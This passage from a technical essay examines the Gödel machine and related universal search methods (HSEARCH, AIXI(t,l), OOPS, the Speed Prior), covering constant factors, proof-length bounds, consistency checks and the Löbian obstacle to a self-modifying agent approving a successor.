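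5 · *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ · (time to compute *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ

steps. The constants *c*ₚ and *d*ₚ depend on *p* but not on *x*. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices. Nobody knows whether it is possible in about *n*² log *n* steps. If a program that provably does so exists, HSEARCH is at most five times slower on large matrices, even though nobody has ever seen that program.

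Sources disagree about the factor of 5. Hutter writes that he could reduce it to just over 4 but no further, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) still gives 5. Schmidhuber states in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that it can be made arbitrarily close to 1, and credits a personal communication from Hutter.

The difference hardly matters compared with *c*ₚ, which Hutter estimates at 40 · 2ᵐ⁺¹ · O(*m*²) for a proof of *m* bits. If the hidden constant is 1, a 100-bit proof takes 10³⁶ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁹ years. The longest proof possible within a 100-year life has 44 bits, less than six characters of ordinary text. The formula to be proved already contains the program and its time bound, so no interesting proof is that short.

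HSEARCH can remember its progress through the proofs from one input to the next, so it spends the time *c*ₚ only once. But Schmidhuber objects that HSEARCH proves more than an agent needs. Its first process looks for programs that are correct on every possible input, even if the agent will receive only one.

### How AIXI(t,l) chooses an action

HSEARCH needs an exact specification of the problem, which an agent in an unknown environment does not have. Hutter designed AIXI(t,l) for such agents. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he first considers limiting AIXI to environments that a program of at most *l* bits can compute in *t* steps. Planning would still take too much computation, because the agent would have to compare all possible sequences of actions and inputs. With ten actions, ten inputs and a horizon of ten rounds, there are 10²⁰ sequences. AIXI(t,l) therefore searches for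 complete agent programs instead of models of the world.

Each program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will collect. In a set-up phase, AIXI(t,l) writes out every string of *L* bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program's estimate never exceeds the reward AIXI's own mixture of environments would predict. It then discards all programs longer than *l* bits. In each round of acting and perceiving, it runs the remaining programs for up to *t* steps each and takes the action with the highest estimate. If a program does not finish in time, its estimate counts as 0.

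If three programs output reward estimates of 5, 7 and 3, AIXI(t,l) follows the second. The proofs exclude programs that overestimate their reward, but they do not help programs that cannot justify a good action. AIXI(t,l) would choose the program with the estimate of 7 over one that would earn 20 but can guarantee only 4. Hutter also points out that control can pass from one program to another in the middle of a plan. The new program may be unable to continue the plan, just as a chess player may find it difficult to take over someone else's game.

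Hutter proves that the set-up takes O(*L*² · 2^*L*) steps and each round takes O(2ˡ · *t*). (Schmidhuber's summary gives the first bound with *L* instead of *L*².) With *l* = 100, *t* = 10⁶ and a hidden constant of 1, one action can take 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, or 4 × 10¹⁹ years at 10⁹ steps per second. To guarantee one action per second with the same *t*, the machine could consider only programs of up to nine bits.

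The actual time per action may be much shorter, because few programs may remain after the set-up. But the set-up can't be shortened in this way, since it goes through all 2^*L* strings. A proof about a program has to include that program, so *L* must be greater than *l*, and Hutter expects it to be much greater. With *L* = 1,000, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

### What an optimal order leaves out

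BIOPS and HSEARCH both run in time of optimal order. For BIOPS, the hidden constant factor is about 1/*P*(*w*). The guarantee is for problems that grow without limit, but an agent with a finite life meets only problems up to some size.

Suppose one method takes 10³⁰ · *n* steps for an input of length *n*, and another takes *n*². The first has the better order of growth, but the second is faster for every *n* below 10³⁰. In a 100-year life, the second can process an input of length 1.8 billion, while the first cannot finish for *n* = 1.

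An O()-optimal method can leave the agent idle for its whole life. If a designer adds a delay equal to the agent's lifetime of *T* steps to the start of such a method, the result is still O()-optimal, because *T* is a constant.

Hutter gives an example from universal search itself, where a simple method and a version that runs in phases have running times of the same order. Li and Vitányi, whose simple method gives one step in 2ᵏ to program *k*, thought its order was worse. The phased search is also a program, so it occurs somewhere in the simple method's list. If it is number 1,000, the simple method gives it one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and is slower only by that constant factor. Hutter recommends the phased version in practice because constants matter too, and he describes his own paper as another warning about O() notation.

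Dividing time among candidate programs works well when there are few of them. A programmer who does not know which of two search methods will be faster can run both in parallel, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's and Hutter's searches, which Schmidhuber calls "academic exercises" in *The New AI* (2003), have enormous constants because they include every possible program.

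### The lever and the shrinking constants

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can avoid these constants because its utility counts every cycle. In his example, the initial solver is AIXI(t,l), and the environment contains a lever that gives a reward with each press. The solver does not press the lever during its set-up phase. The axioms describe the lever and allow a short proof that it is better to interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

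If the set-up takes 10³⁰⁷ steps, a machine that can only run AIXI(t,l) earns no reward in its lifetime. If a Gödel machine's searcher gets half the cycles, and the right proof technique has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and needs 10⁶ steps, the machine starts pressing the lever after at most 73 minutes, having lost about a millionth of its life. But this result depends on the designer's axioms, and a designer who knew about the lever could simply have written a solver that presses it.

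Schmidhuber makes the more general claim that the searcher can rewrite itself. The proof searchers in HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) are fixed, so their constants never change. A Gödel machine can in principle prove that a faster searcher would be useful and install it. Schmidhuber writes that finding such a rewrite takes "some initial fraction" of the lifetime, and that after the rewrite the limits of O()-optimality need no longer be an issue.

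The old searcher has to find the first of these proofs at its own speed. Suppose it has all the cycles, and that a technique with a probability of 2⁻³⁸ can justify a searcher that is 1,000 times faster. If the technique needs 10⁶ steps, it finishes in phase 58, after at most 18 years. The new searcher can complete phase 70 in the remaining 82 years, whereas the old one would have reached only phase 60 in the full lifetime. The thousandfold speed-up adds ten phases, which gives room for two and a half more instructions from the set of 16. To reach phase 80, where the technique with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ succeeds, the new searcher would have to be almost a million times faster than the old one.

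A rewrite can achieve more by changing the probabilities. If it raises that technique's probability from 2⁻⁶⁰ to 2⁻³⁰, the search takes 26 days instead of 77 million years. Schmidhuber expects rewrites of this kind. But the machine must first prove that the new probabilities are better, and that proof may be as hard to find as the technique they are meant to favour.

The claim is therefore correct about what the design permits. A Gödel machine does not have to keep a slow searcher, and in this respect it is better than HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l). Whether a particular machine ever benefits depends on how long it takes to find its first useful proof, which the designer largely determines by choosing the axioms, the instructions and *P*.

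### Reusing earlier solutions

A searcher can also shorten later searches by building on earlier ones. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) does this for a sequence of tasks whose solutions are quick to check. When it solves a task, it stores the successful program in memory that later programs can read, copy and call but not overwrite. On the next task, it spends half its time testing programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half testing new programs, which may also use any of the stored code. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, so trying to reuse old solutions slows the search by only a small factor even when they are useless.

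Storing solutions can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the technique with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ consists of three parts, each with probability 2⁻²⁰. The first part solves one task, and the first two together solve another. If each test takes 10⁶ steps, OOPS finds the first part in 37 minutes and then each of the others in at most 73 minutes, because it spends only half its time extending the latest solution. It has the whole technique after about three hours instead of 77 million years. But if the first two parts solve nothing on their own, OOPS does not store them, and the search takes as long as before.

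Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. He first gave OOPS the simpler task of writing *k* ones followed by *k* twos, and it found a general program for this in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It reused the earlier program to change the probabilities of its next instructions, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

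This demonstrates the method, but on a small scale. Schmidhuber chose a first task whose solution was useful for the second, and he supplied some instructions specifically for the puzzle. A factor of 1,000 also corresponds to only ten phases of search.

A Gödel machine can use OOPS to search for proofs because proofs are quick to check. It can do so only while its original searcher is in place, since a rewrite may replace the searcher or delete the stored techniques. OOPS cannot directly choose an agent's actions, because an agent with a single life cannot quickly check whether a way of behaving works well.

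Schmidhuber illustrates the problem with two boxes, of which the agent may open only one per round. In round *n*, the left box contains 100*n* francs and the right box contains 2ⁿ. The left box contains more in each of the first nine rounds, so an agent that searches for the behaviour that would have earned the most so far opens it again in round 10. But in that round the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024, which the agent has to predict before it acts.

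Schmidhuber therefore outlines an agent with two copies of OOPS. In each round, the first copy spends a fixed time looking for a better program to predict the environment. The second then spends a fixed time looking for a plan that does well according to the best predictor so far, and the agent carries out the plan's next action. The agent always acts on time, but he concedes that this may not be the best way to divide limited time.

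### Making prediction affordable

AIXI's predictions are incomputable because they rely on Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs by their length and ignores how long they run. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior also accounts for running time. He derived it from the postulate that all data no method can compute within time *t* have a total probability at most proportional to 1/*t*.

Schmidhuber describes the prior as the output of a machine that writes its own program by tossing a coin. Each new bit of the program takes one toss. The machine also needs a head each time it doubles its time allowance, and otherwise it stops. Reading a new bit halves the allowance, so restoring it takes an extra head. Each bit therefore halves the program's probability twice, once through the toss that sets the bit and once through the extra head.

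Filan and colleagues confirm this with a formula. Up to a constant factor, a program of *l* bits that produces the data in *t* steps contributes 2⁻²ˡ/*t* to the Speed Prior. They also propose a variant in which it contributes 2⁻ˡ/*t*. Suppose program A has 10 bits and takes 2³⁰ steps, while program B has 25 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
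| Solomonoff's | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | A, by a factor of 32,768 |
| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | A, by a factor of 1,024 |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | B, by a factor of 32 |

The two speed priors can thus lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. They also differ in what theorists can prove about them:

| | Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate it for any data | Exponential in the length of the data | Doubly exponential |
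| Time if a program can produce the data in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Errors in predicting *n* bits of such data | O(log *n*) | O(log *n*) |
| Guarantee for random data | Unknown | Small extra loss, if the probabilities are easy to estimate |

No polynomial-time method closely approximates either prior for all data. Filan and colleagues prove this by assuming that such a method exists and using it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the method assigns the lower probability. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a predictor based on the method should make only O(log *n*) errors on it, but by construction the predictor gets every bit wrong.

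A prediction can therefore be computable and still take longer than an agent's finite life. The general bound for Schmidhuber's prior grows roughly as 2²ⁿ for *n* bits of data, which exceeds the number of cycles in a 100-year life at 31 bits. The polynomial bound grows more slowly, but it contains a constant factor of 2²ˡ, where *l* is the length of a program that produces the data. For a 20-bit program that takes 10⁶ steps, the product is 10¹⁸ steps, so one prediction would take about a third of the agent's life.

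## Working out what can be proved before the life ends

A Gödel machine can miss a useful rewrite because its axioms allow no proof that the rewrite is useful, or because it cannot complete an existing proof in its remaining time and memory. Schmidhuber accepts both limits. He writes that even with unlimited resources, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak.

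If the axioms leave out the reward for an input such as 01, only a new axiom can help. But a faster machine can help with the proof technique in the previous section that has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. That technique does lead to a proof but may take 77 million years, which a machine a million times faster would reduce to 77 years.

A machine may also have enough time to complete a proof but not enough memory. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) compares the memory a proof needs to the smallest blackboard on which a lecturer could present it, since each lemma has to stay on the board until its last use. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas and each uses the one before it twice. A machine that stores the lemmas carries out 30 derivations, while one that has no room to store them and derives each again whenever it is needed carries out about a billion.

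### Checking every possible history

The best-known unprovable and undecidable statements, such as the claim that a program never halts, concern infinitely many cases. An agent that lives for *T* cycles and can receive only finitely many different inputs has finitely many possible histories, so a program can go through all of them.

Suppose an agent has three cycles left and receives one input bit in each, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Its present program earns 1 whenever the input is 1. Rewriting the program would take up the first cycle. After that, the new program would earn 2 whenever the input matches the previous one.

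| Inputs | Reward without the rewrite | Reward with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 4 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 |

The rewrite has the higher expected reward, so the target theorem is true, and the table contains everything needed to prove it. The same method works for any finite life if the axioms describe the machine completely and give the probability and reward of every input. If the axioms don't specify a reward, the agent can check every history and still not know the expected reward.

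One input bit per cycle for 300 cycles gives 2³⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking them at a billion per second would take about 6.5 × 10⁷³ years, although the 300 cycles last less than a millionth of a second. Checking them takes little memory, because the machine can erase each history once it has added the result to a running total.

The machine can save time by computing the shared beginning of several histories only once. If it then needs one step for each simulated cycle, it takes 73 years to check everything that could happen over 60 cycles and 146 years, longer than its life, to check 61. If an input bit arrives only once a second, the machine takes 68 years to check everything that could happen over the next 30 seconds.

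Pudlák proves that if a statement about a number *n* is true, and every "for all" and "there is" in it has a stated limit, then it has a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in *n*. But *n* may be huge even when the statement is short. For example, the number 2³⁰⁰ can be written in one line, but a proof with 2³⁰⁰ symbols would not fit on any computer.

In the example, the agent can prove in a few lines that the rewrite is better on average. The inputs are independent, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Over *n* cycles, the present program therefore earns *n*/2 on average and the rewrite earns *n* − 1, so the rewrite is better whenever *n* is greater than 2. For 300 cycles the averages are 150 and 299. The proof covers all 2³⁰⁰ histories at once. An agent has time to prove things about long stretches of its life only if they contain regularities like this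 one.

### Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem

Rice's theorem appears to rule out a Gödel machine. It applies to any property of the function a program computes, such as whether the program ever outputs 1, that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

No method can decide for every program whether it outputs 1, because such a method would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine M halts, one could write a program that runs M and then outputs 1. This program outputs 1 if and only if M halts. Whether a rewrite is useful looks like the same kind of question.

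Schmidhuber replies that the theorem is about infinite domains, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events within a limited life. For an agent that dies at *T*, the question is whether M halts early enough for the program to output 1 before *T*. Running M for up to *T* steps answers it. Schmidhuber also points out that a Gödel machine does not have to decide every case. It ignores improvements whose value is undecidable and uses those it can prove useful.

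This is a good answer to the claim that the machine can never prove anything interesting. But the check may take the agent's whole life, so many questions that were undecidable for a machine with unlimited time would take too long to answer on a machine with a limited lifetime.

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem (1967) states that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. For example, the second program may need 40 steps where the first needs 2⁴⁰, and a third program improves on the second in the same way.

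A finite life also weakens this result. The finitely many exceptions may include every input that the agent will live to read, so the faster program may never be faster during that life. A machine with a fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best for the agent's remaining life. That program may be a table of answers, but the agent would have to work out the answers to fill it, and a table with one bit for every 40-bit input takes up 137 gigabytes.

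Blum's theorem still matters if the utility function depends on inputs of every length. Schmidhuber mentions it when discussing pathological utility functions and environments in which a Gödel machine can never prove a target theorem. Suppose a designer rewards the agent only for installing the fastest program for one of Blum's functions, judged over all inputs. No program qualifies, so every rewrite is worth 0, no better than doing nothing. The designer can avoid this by rewarding speed only on inputs that the agent meets before *T*.

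### The limit on self-prediction

Even a machine with a short life and a complete description of itself also can't run a program that always predicts an agent's decision early, whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose it could, and an agent on the same machine had to decide by cycle 1,000 whether to press a lever. A designer could then write a policy that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

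A predictor can avoid the error only by answering too late for the contrarian policy to act on the answer. If the policy needs ten cycles to read the announcement and do the opposite, a predictor that is never wrong must still be running in cycle 990, ten cycles before the life ends. However well written, it can save at most ten cycles on this policy.

The argument still allows self-prediction in easier cases. A program can predict immediately that a policy whose only instruction is "press the lever" will press it. A separate, faster computer can also predict the contrarian policy, as long as the policy cannot read the prediction in time.

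Deciding whether a program halts within *t* steps is hard for the same reason. Suppose a program H decides this for any machine that starts on its own description. As in the halting argument, an engineer can use H to build a machine D that runs H on D's own description and then does the opposite, looping forever if H answers "yes" and halting if H answers "no". H therefore cannot correctly answer "yes" about D, and it can correctly answer "no" only if the answer comes too late for D to halt within *t* steps. If D needs ten steps to halt after the answer, H must take more than *t* − 10 steps.

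Running D for *t* steps takes about as long, so no method that works for every machine is much faster than running the machine. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* credits Blum with studying this time-bounded halting problem in 1966, when researchers were adapting arguments about undecidability to the study of computing time.

A Gödel machine has this problem whenever it compares a rewrite with continuing its current search, because in general it has no quick way to find out what that search will turn up. It must therefore prove that the rewrite is worthwhile whatever the search would have found.

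### How fast a machine could find proofs

In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how much time a proof search needs. He imagined a machine that determines whether a given formula has a proof of *n* symbols. He wrote φ(*n*) for the number of steps the best such machine takes on the hardest formula, and asked how fast φ(*n*) grows.

Gödel stated that φ(*n*) is at least *k* · *n* for some constant *k*. If it were close to *k* · *n*, or even to *k* · *n*², he wrote, the consequences would be of "the greatest importance", because a machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would choose *n* so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

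The table shows what this would mean for a proof of a million binary symbols, with *k* = 1 and a billion steps per second.

| Growth of φ(*n*) | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| *n*² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 2ⁿ (trying every string) | 2^1,000,000 | A number of years with about 300,000 digits |

If the time needed to decide whether a statement has a proof of length at most *n* grew only linearly or quadratically with *n*, a Gödel machine could set *n* to the length of the longest proof it could still use. If no such proof existed, it could stop searching and give all its cycles to the solver. It would also have time to find nearly every proof short enough to write down.

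Buss (1995) proved Gödel's lower bound in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, using another contrarian construction that Buss (2021) outlines in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. For any machine M that is supposedly faster than the bound allows, the proof builds a formula stating that M does not accept that same formula within a certain number of steps. If the formula is true, it has a proof of at most *n* symbols, but M has failed to accept it in time.

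This lower bound is far below the time needed to try every string. Deciding whether a proof of *n* symbols exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that Gödel's letter came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first formulation of this question.

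Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(*n*) grows slowly. Buss argues against this because mathematics is hard for people and machines, even working together, and some of the hard parts amount to searching for proofs of moderate length. This is an argument from experience, not a proof. Even if it is right, it concerns the hardest formulas, and the target theorems a particular agent needs may be much easier.

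### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

New axioms can make unprovable statements provable, and they can also shorten proofs that were too long to carry out. Gödel announced a result of the second kind in 1936 for a series of systems of arithmetic. The lowest system can refer only to numbers, the next also to sets of numbers, the one after that to sets of such sets, and so on. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, each system has some theorem with a proof of *k* lines in the next system up, but whose shortest proof in the original system has more than *f*(*k*) lines. If *f*(*k*) is 2ᵏ and *k* is 100, the longer proof has more than 10³⁰ lines.

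Gödel did not publish a proof of this claim. Other logicians later proved a version that counts symbols instead of lines, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the original claim, which counts lines.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that the shortening does not require a whole new system. Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let A be any statement that T cannot prove. Adding A to T as an axiom then shortens some proofs of statements that T could already prove, again by more than any computable function. Pudlák presents their short argument, which runs as follows:

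1. Suppose some computable function *f* did limit how much longer proofs in T can be.
2. For any statement B, the statement "A or B" has a short proof once A is an axiom. If T alone can prove "A or B", it must therefore have a proof whose length is below a limit that one can calculate from *f*.
3. A program could check every proof up to that limit and so decide whether T proves "A or B".
4. T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B. But no program can decide, for every B, what a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic proves, so there is no such *f*.

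Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine might speed itself up by adding theorems it has derived to its axioms, or by substituting them for the original ones. This shortens proofs less than Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's result might suggest. A derived theorem shortens a proof by at most the length of its own derivation, because the machine could otherwise have included that derivation once and reused the result. But it can shorten the search far more. Suppose a technique needs ten instructions to derive a fact and two to fetch it as an axiom. With a set of 16 instructions, the shorter technique is 16⁸, or about four billion, times as probable.

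The machine can justify such a change itself, because the new axioms follow from the old ones. Schmidhuber leaves open the practical question of which generally useful theorems a designer should include from the start.

An axiom that does not follow from the old ones can save far more, but the machine cannot prove it, so someone else has to supply it. Gödel made the same exception in his letter, where the machine replaces the mathematician in everything except setting up the axioms.

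### Proving that there is no short contradiction

An agent considering a stronger axiom might check only that the axiom will not lead to a contradiction, rather than prove that it is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out the most general version of this check. A consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it also cannot prove the consistency of a stronger theory that extends it.

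But an agent with a finite life does not need to rule out proofs of contradictions of every length. If it keeps whole proofs in a memory of 10¹² binary cells, it only needs to rule out those of up to 10¹² bits. Let Con(T, *n*) be the statement that no proof in T of length *n* or less ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, then Con(T, *n*) is provable in T for every *n*, by checking that no string of length *n* or less is such a proof. The interesting question is how short a proof of Con(T, *n*) can be.

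Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that any proof of Con(T, *n*) in T must have length at least *n* to the power of some positive constant. His method adapts Gödel's original argument to a sentence that means "I have no proof in T of length *n* or less". If T is consistent, this sentence is true and all its proofs in T are longer than *n*. The sentence also follows from Con(T, *n*) in relatively few steps, so a very short proof of Con(T, *n*) would give a proof of the sentence of length *n* or less, which cannot exist.

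Pudlák found proofs of polynomial length in 1986, and later improved the bound to O(*n*) for many theories with finitely many axioms. A proof of length *n* can contain only formulas up to a certain complexity, and T can define truth for those formulas. T can then prove that its axioms are true under this definition and that each rule of inference preserves truth, so a false formula such as 0 = 1 cannot appear in a proof of that length.

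Here are the lengths for *n* = 10¹², without constant factors and with logarithms to base 2. The middle two rows apply to a proof system in which an object can be named once it has been proved to exist.

| Method or bound | Length of the proof of Con(T, *n*) |
|---|---|
| Checking every string of *n* bits | More than 2^(10¹²) |
| Pudlák's method, O(*n*) | 10¹² |
| Lower bound, *n*/(log *n*)² | 6.3 × 10⁸ |
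| With "T is consistent" as an extra axiom | 40 |

The last proof is so short because it only has to substitute *n*, which has 40 binary digits, into the new axiom. At one symbol per cycle, the machine could write a proof of 10¹² symbols in 17 minutes. To cover proofs as long as the agent's entire life of 3.2 × 10¹⁸ cycles, it would need at least ten days according to the lower bound, and the whole life using Pudlák's method.

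When a theory T proves that it has no short contradiction, the proof may provide little reassurance. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, argues that anyone who finds proofs in T convincing presumably already accepts that T is consistent. An inconsistent T would also prove that it has no short contradiction, because it would prove every statement.

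The check is more useful if the agent's present axioms S can certify a stronger theory T. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, conjectures that if T proves that S is consistent, no polynomial in *n* bounds the length of proofs in S of Con(T, *n*). An agent that wanted to add "my present axioms are consistent" might then be unable to finish the check, even if it covered only proofs short enough to write in the agent's lifetime. Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon, since a proof of it would also show that P is not equal to NP.

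Some stronger axioms can be checked with shorter proofs. Pudlák reports an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš that applies if S has finitely many axioms and meets a technical condition. In that case, there are true statements that S cannot prove, but S can prove, in length polynomial in *n*, that adding one of them as an axiom creates no short contradiction.

Even a successful consistency check does not show that an axiom is true. Suppose the axioms leave open the reward for the input 01. An agent could add an axiom that the reward is 100 or one that it is −100. Neither contradicts the old axioms, but at least one is false, and a false axiom could lead the agent to make a harmful rewrite. An agent needs more than consistency to trust what the new axioms prove, and Löb's theorem limits what more it can prove about them.

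### Rewrites that remain provable

Some rewrites avoid most of these difficulties because the agent can compare two futures without predicting either. One is Schmidhuber's rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. The agent does not need to know what the search will find, only that the new searcher will find it sooner. Suppose the subroutine uses 20 per cent of the searcher's cycles and the rewrite takes 10,000 cycles to install. The new searcher then does in 90,000 cycles what used to take 100,000, so it catches up with the old one 100,000 cycles (a tenth of a millisecond) after the start of the rewrite and stays ahead from then on.

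To complete the proof, the machine must show that the new subroutine gives the same results as the old one. It must also account for any discovery that would have come during the first 100,000 cycles and is now delayed by up to 10,000 cycles. If the axioms limit the reward per cycle, the machine can calculate the most reward that could be lost to this delay and compare it with the least it expects to gain.

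Running proof techniques earlier must also be an advantage. Schmidhuber notes that a technique that reads the agent's inputs may produce different proofs when it starts at different times. A faster searcher might run such a technique just before an important input arrives and miss a proof that the slower one would have found. The machine can rule this out most easily for techniques that don't read inputs. For the others, it has to show that the possible loss is small.

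The agent with the empty fridge can use a similar comparison. It does not have time to plan the best route before the shops close, but Schmidhuber points out that it only needs to prove that it should set off now. He uses the relaxed target theorem here, so it is enough to show that going is at least as good as staying. The rewrite changes what the agent does this evening and leaves less urgent decisions, such as the details of the route and tomorrow's plans, for later.

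Suppose the agent loses at most 2 units of reward from missed work if it makes the trip, whichever reasonable route it takes, and at least 10 if it goes a night without food. Suppose also that once it is back home, it can do everything it could have done if it had stayed. Going is then better by at least 8 units, and the agent can prove this without calculating the total reward for the rest of its life in either case. If it considered replacing its whole program instead, the two futures could differ in every later cycle, and it would have to finish a proof covering all those differences before the shops closed.

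## Approving a successor that also reasons by proof

Before going to the shops, an agent only has to show that this one decision is good. A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher is harder to approve, because the new program will make further rewrites based on its own proofs. The present program cannot check proofs that do not exist yet, so it has to show in advance that whatever the new program proves will be true.

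A designer who approves a Gödel machine reasons, without noticing it, that the machine makes only rewrites it has proved useful, that what it proves is true, and that its rewrites will therefore be useful. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described why an agent cannot simply repeat this argument about a successor with the same axioms, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum announcement of their draft, explains that they were studying "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of highly similar agents and so create a repeating pattern.

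### Where the argument needs trust

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the question using a simple agent. The agent has a fallback action for every observation and a component called the suggester that may propose a different one. Each proposal includes a proof that the proposed action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

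Suppose that an agent's fallback is worth 0.5, and that it could instead replace itself with a new agent of the same design. The new agent will see a red or a green light with equal probability. Its own fallback is worth 0.4 after red and 0.7 after green, or 0.55 on average. The old agent would like to argue as follows:

1. If the new agent always took its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.55, which is more than 0.5.
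2. The new agent departs from its fallback only if it has a proof that the other action is at least as good. (The old agent can establish this by reading the new agent's code.)
3. Whatever the new agent proves is true.
4. The new agent's action is therefore at least as good as its fallback after either light, and the rewrite is worth at least 0.55.

Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary facts about the environment and the program. Step 3 is a claim about every possible proof in the new agent's formal theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. If both agents use the same theory, the old agent has to prove within that theory that everything the theory proves is true.

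### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove "if *p* has a proof in the theory, then *p* is true" for every statement *p*. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove this only for statements that it can also prove outright.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, as an example. Suppose the hypothesis is false. A theory that proved "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" would then also prove the false hypothesis.

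The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then *p*", written □ψ → *p*. Gödel's method of encoding formulas as numbers makes such a sentence possible. The proof starts from the assumption that the theory proves □*p* → *p*.

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → *p*, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ also has one, because a record of checking the first proof shows that it exists.
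3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of *p*. So if ψ has a proof, *p* has one too.
4. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the theory, which therefore proves □ψ → □*p*. With the assumption, it proves □ψ → *p*.
5. But □ψ → *p* is equivalent to ψ, so the theory has now proved ψ. Checking that proof gives □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ → *p*, the theory proves *p*.

If the old agent's theory proved step 3 of its argument for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and the claim that an action worth 0.1 after a red light is at least as good as the fallback worth 0.4. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the new fallback would provably be the worst of all possible policies. So if its axioms are consistent, the old agent can't prove step 3 for every statement. The rewrite may still be good, and a designer who assumes more than the agent does may be able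 to see that.

### What this means for a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent of this kind whose fallback is to keep running the same program. The obstacle then affects both sides of the target theorem. If the rewrite keeps a proof searcher with the same axioms, the machine lacks the step it needs to show that the new program will do well. It also has trouble showing that continuing is worse, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, its searcher could prove any target theorem and might, by luck, install the best possible program.

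Even the rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines now looks doubtful, because finding later rewrites sooner is an advantage only if they are improvements. If the axioms are inconsistent, the faster searcher might install a harmful program sooner.

Fallenstein and Soares slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback. Suppose that 1,000 cycles remain, that the axioms limit the reward to 1 per cycle, and that pressing a lever earns 1 in every cycle from now on. Switching to a lever-pressing program earns 1,000. Continuing to search earns at most 999 if it takes at least one more unrewarded cycle, whatever the search finds. The machine can prove this without trusting any future proof, but few useful rewrites are so clearly unbeatable.

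Schmidhuber writes that any proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all later rewrites it affects, so that all "meta-levels" of self-improvement collapse into one. He is right about what the theorem means, because utility includes the effects of everything the machine does until *T*. But the machine may be unable to prove such a theorem. A single proof has to cover everything the machine needs to know about its successors, and Löb's theorem rules out the most natural way of completing it. The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A designer may assume this, but the machine cannot prove it from those axioms.

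### Successors with weaker theories

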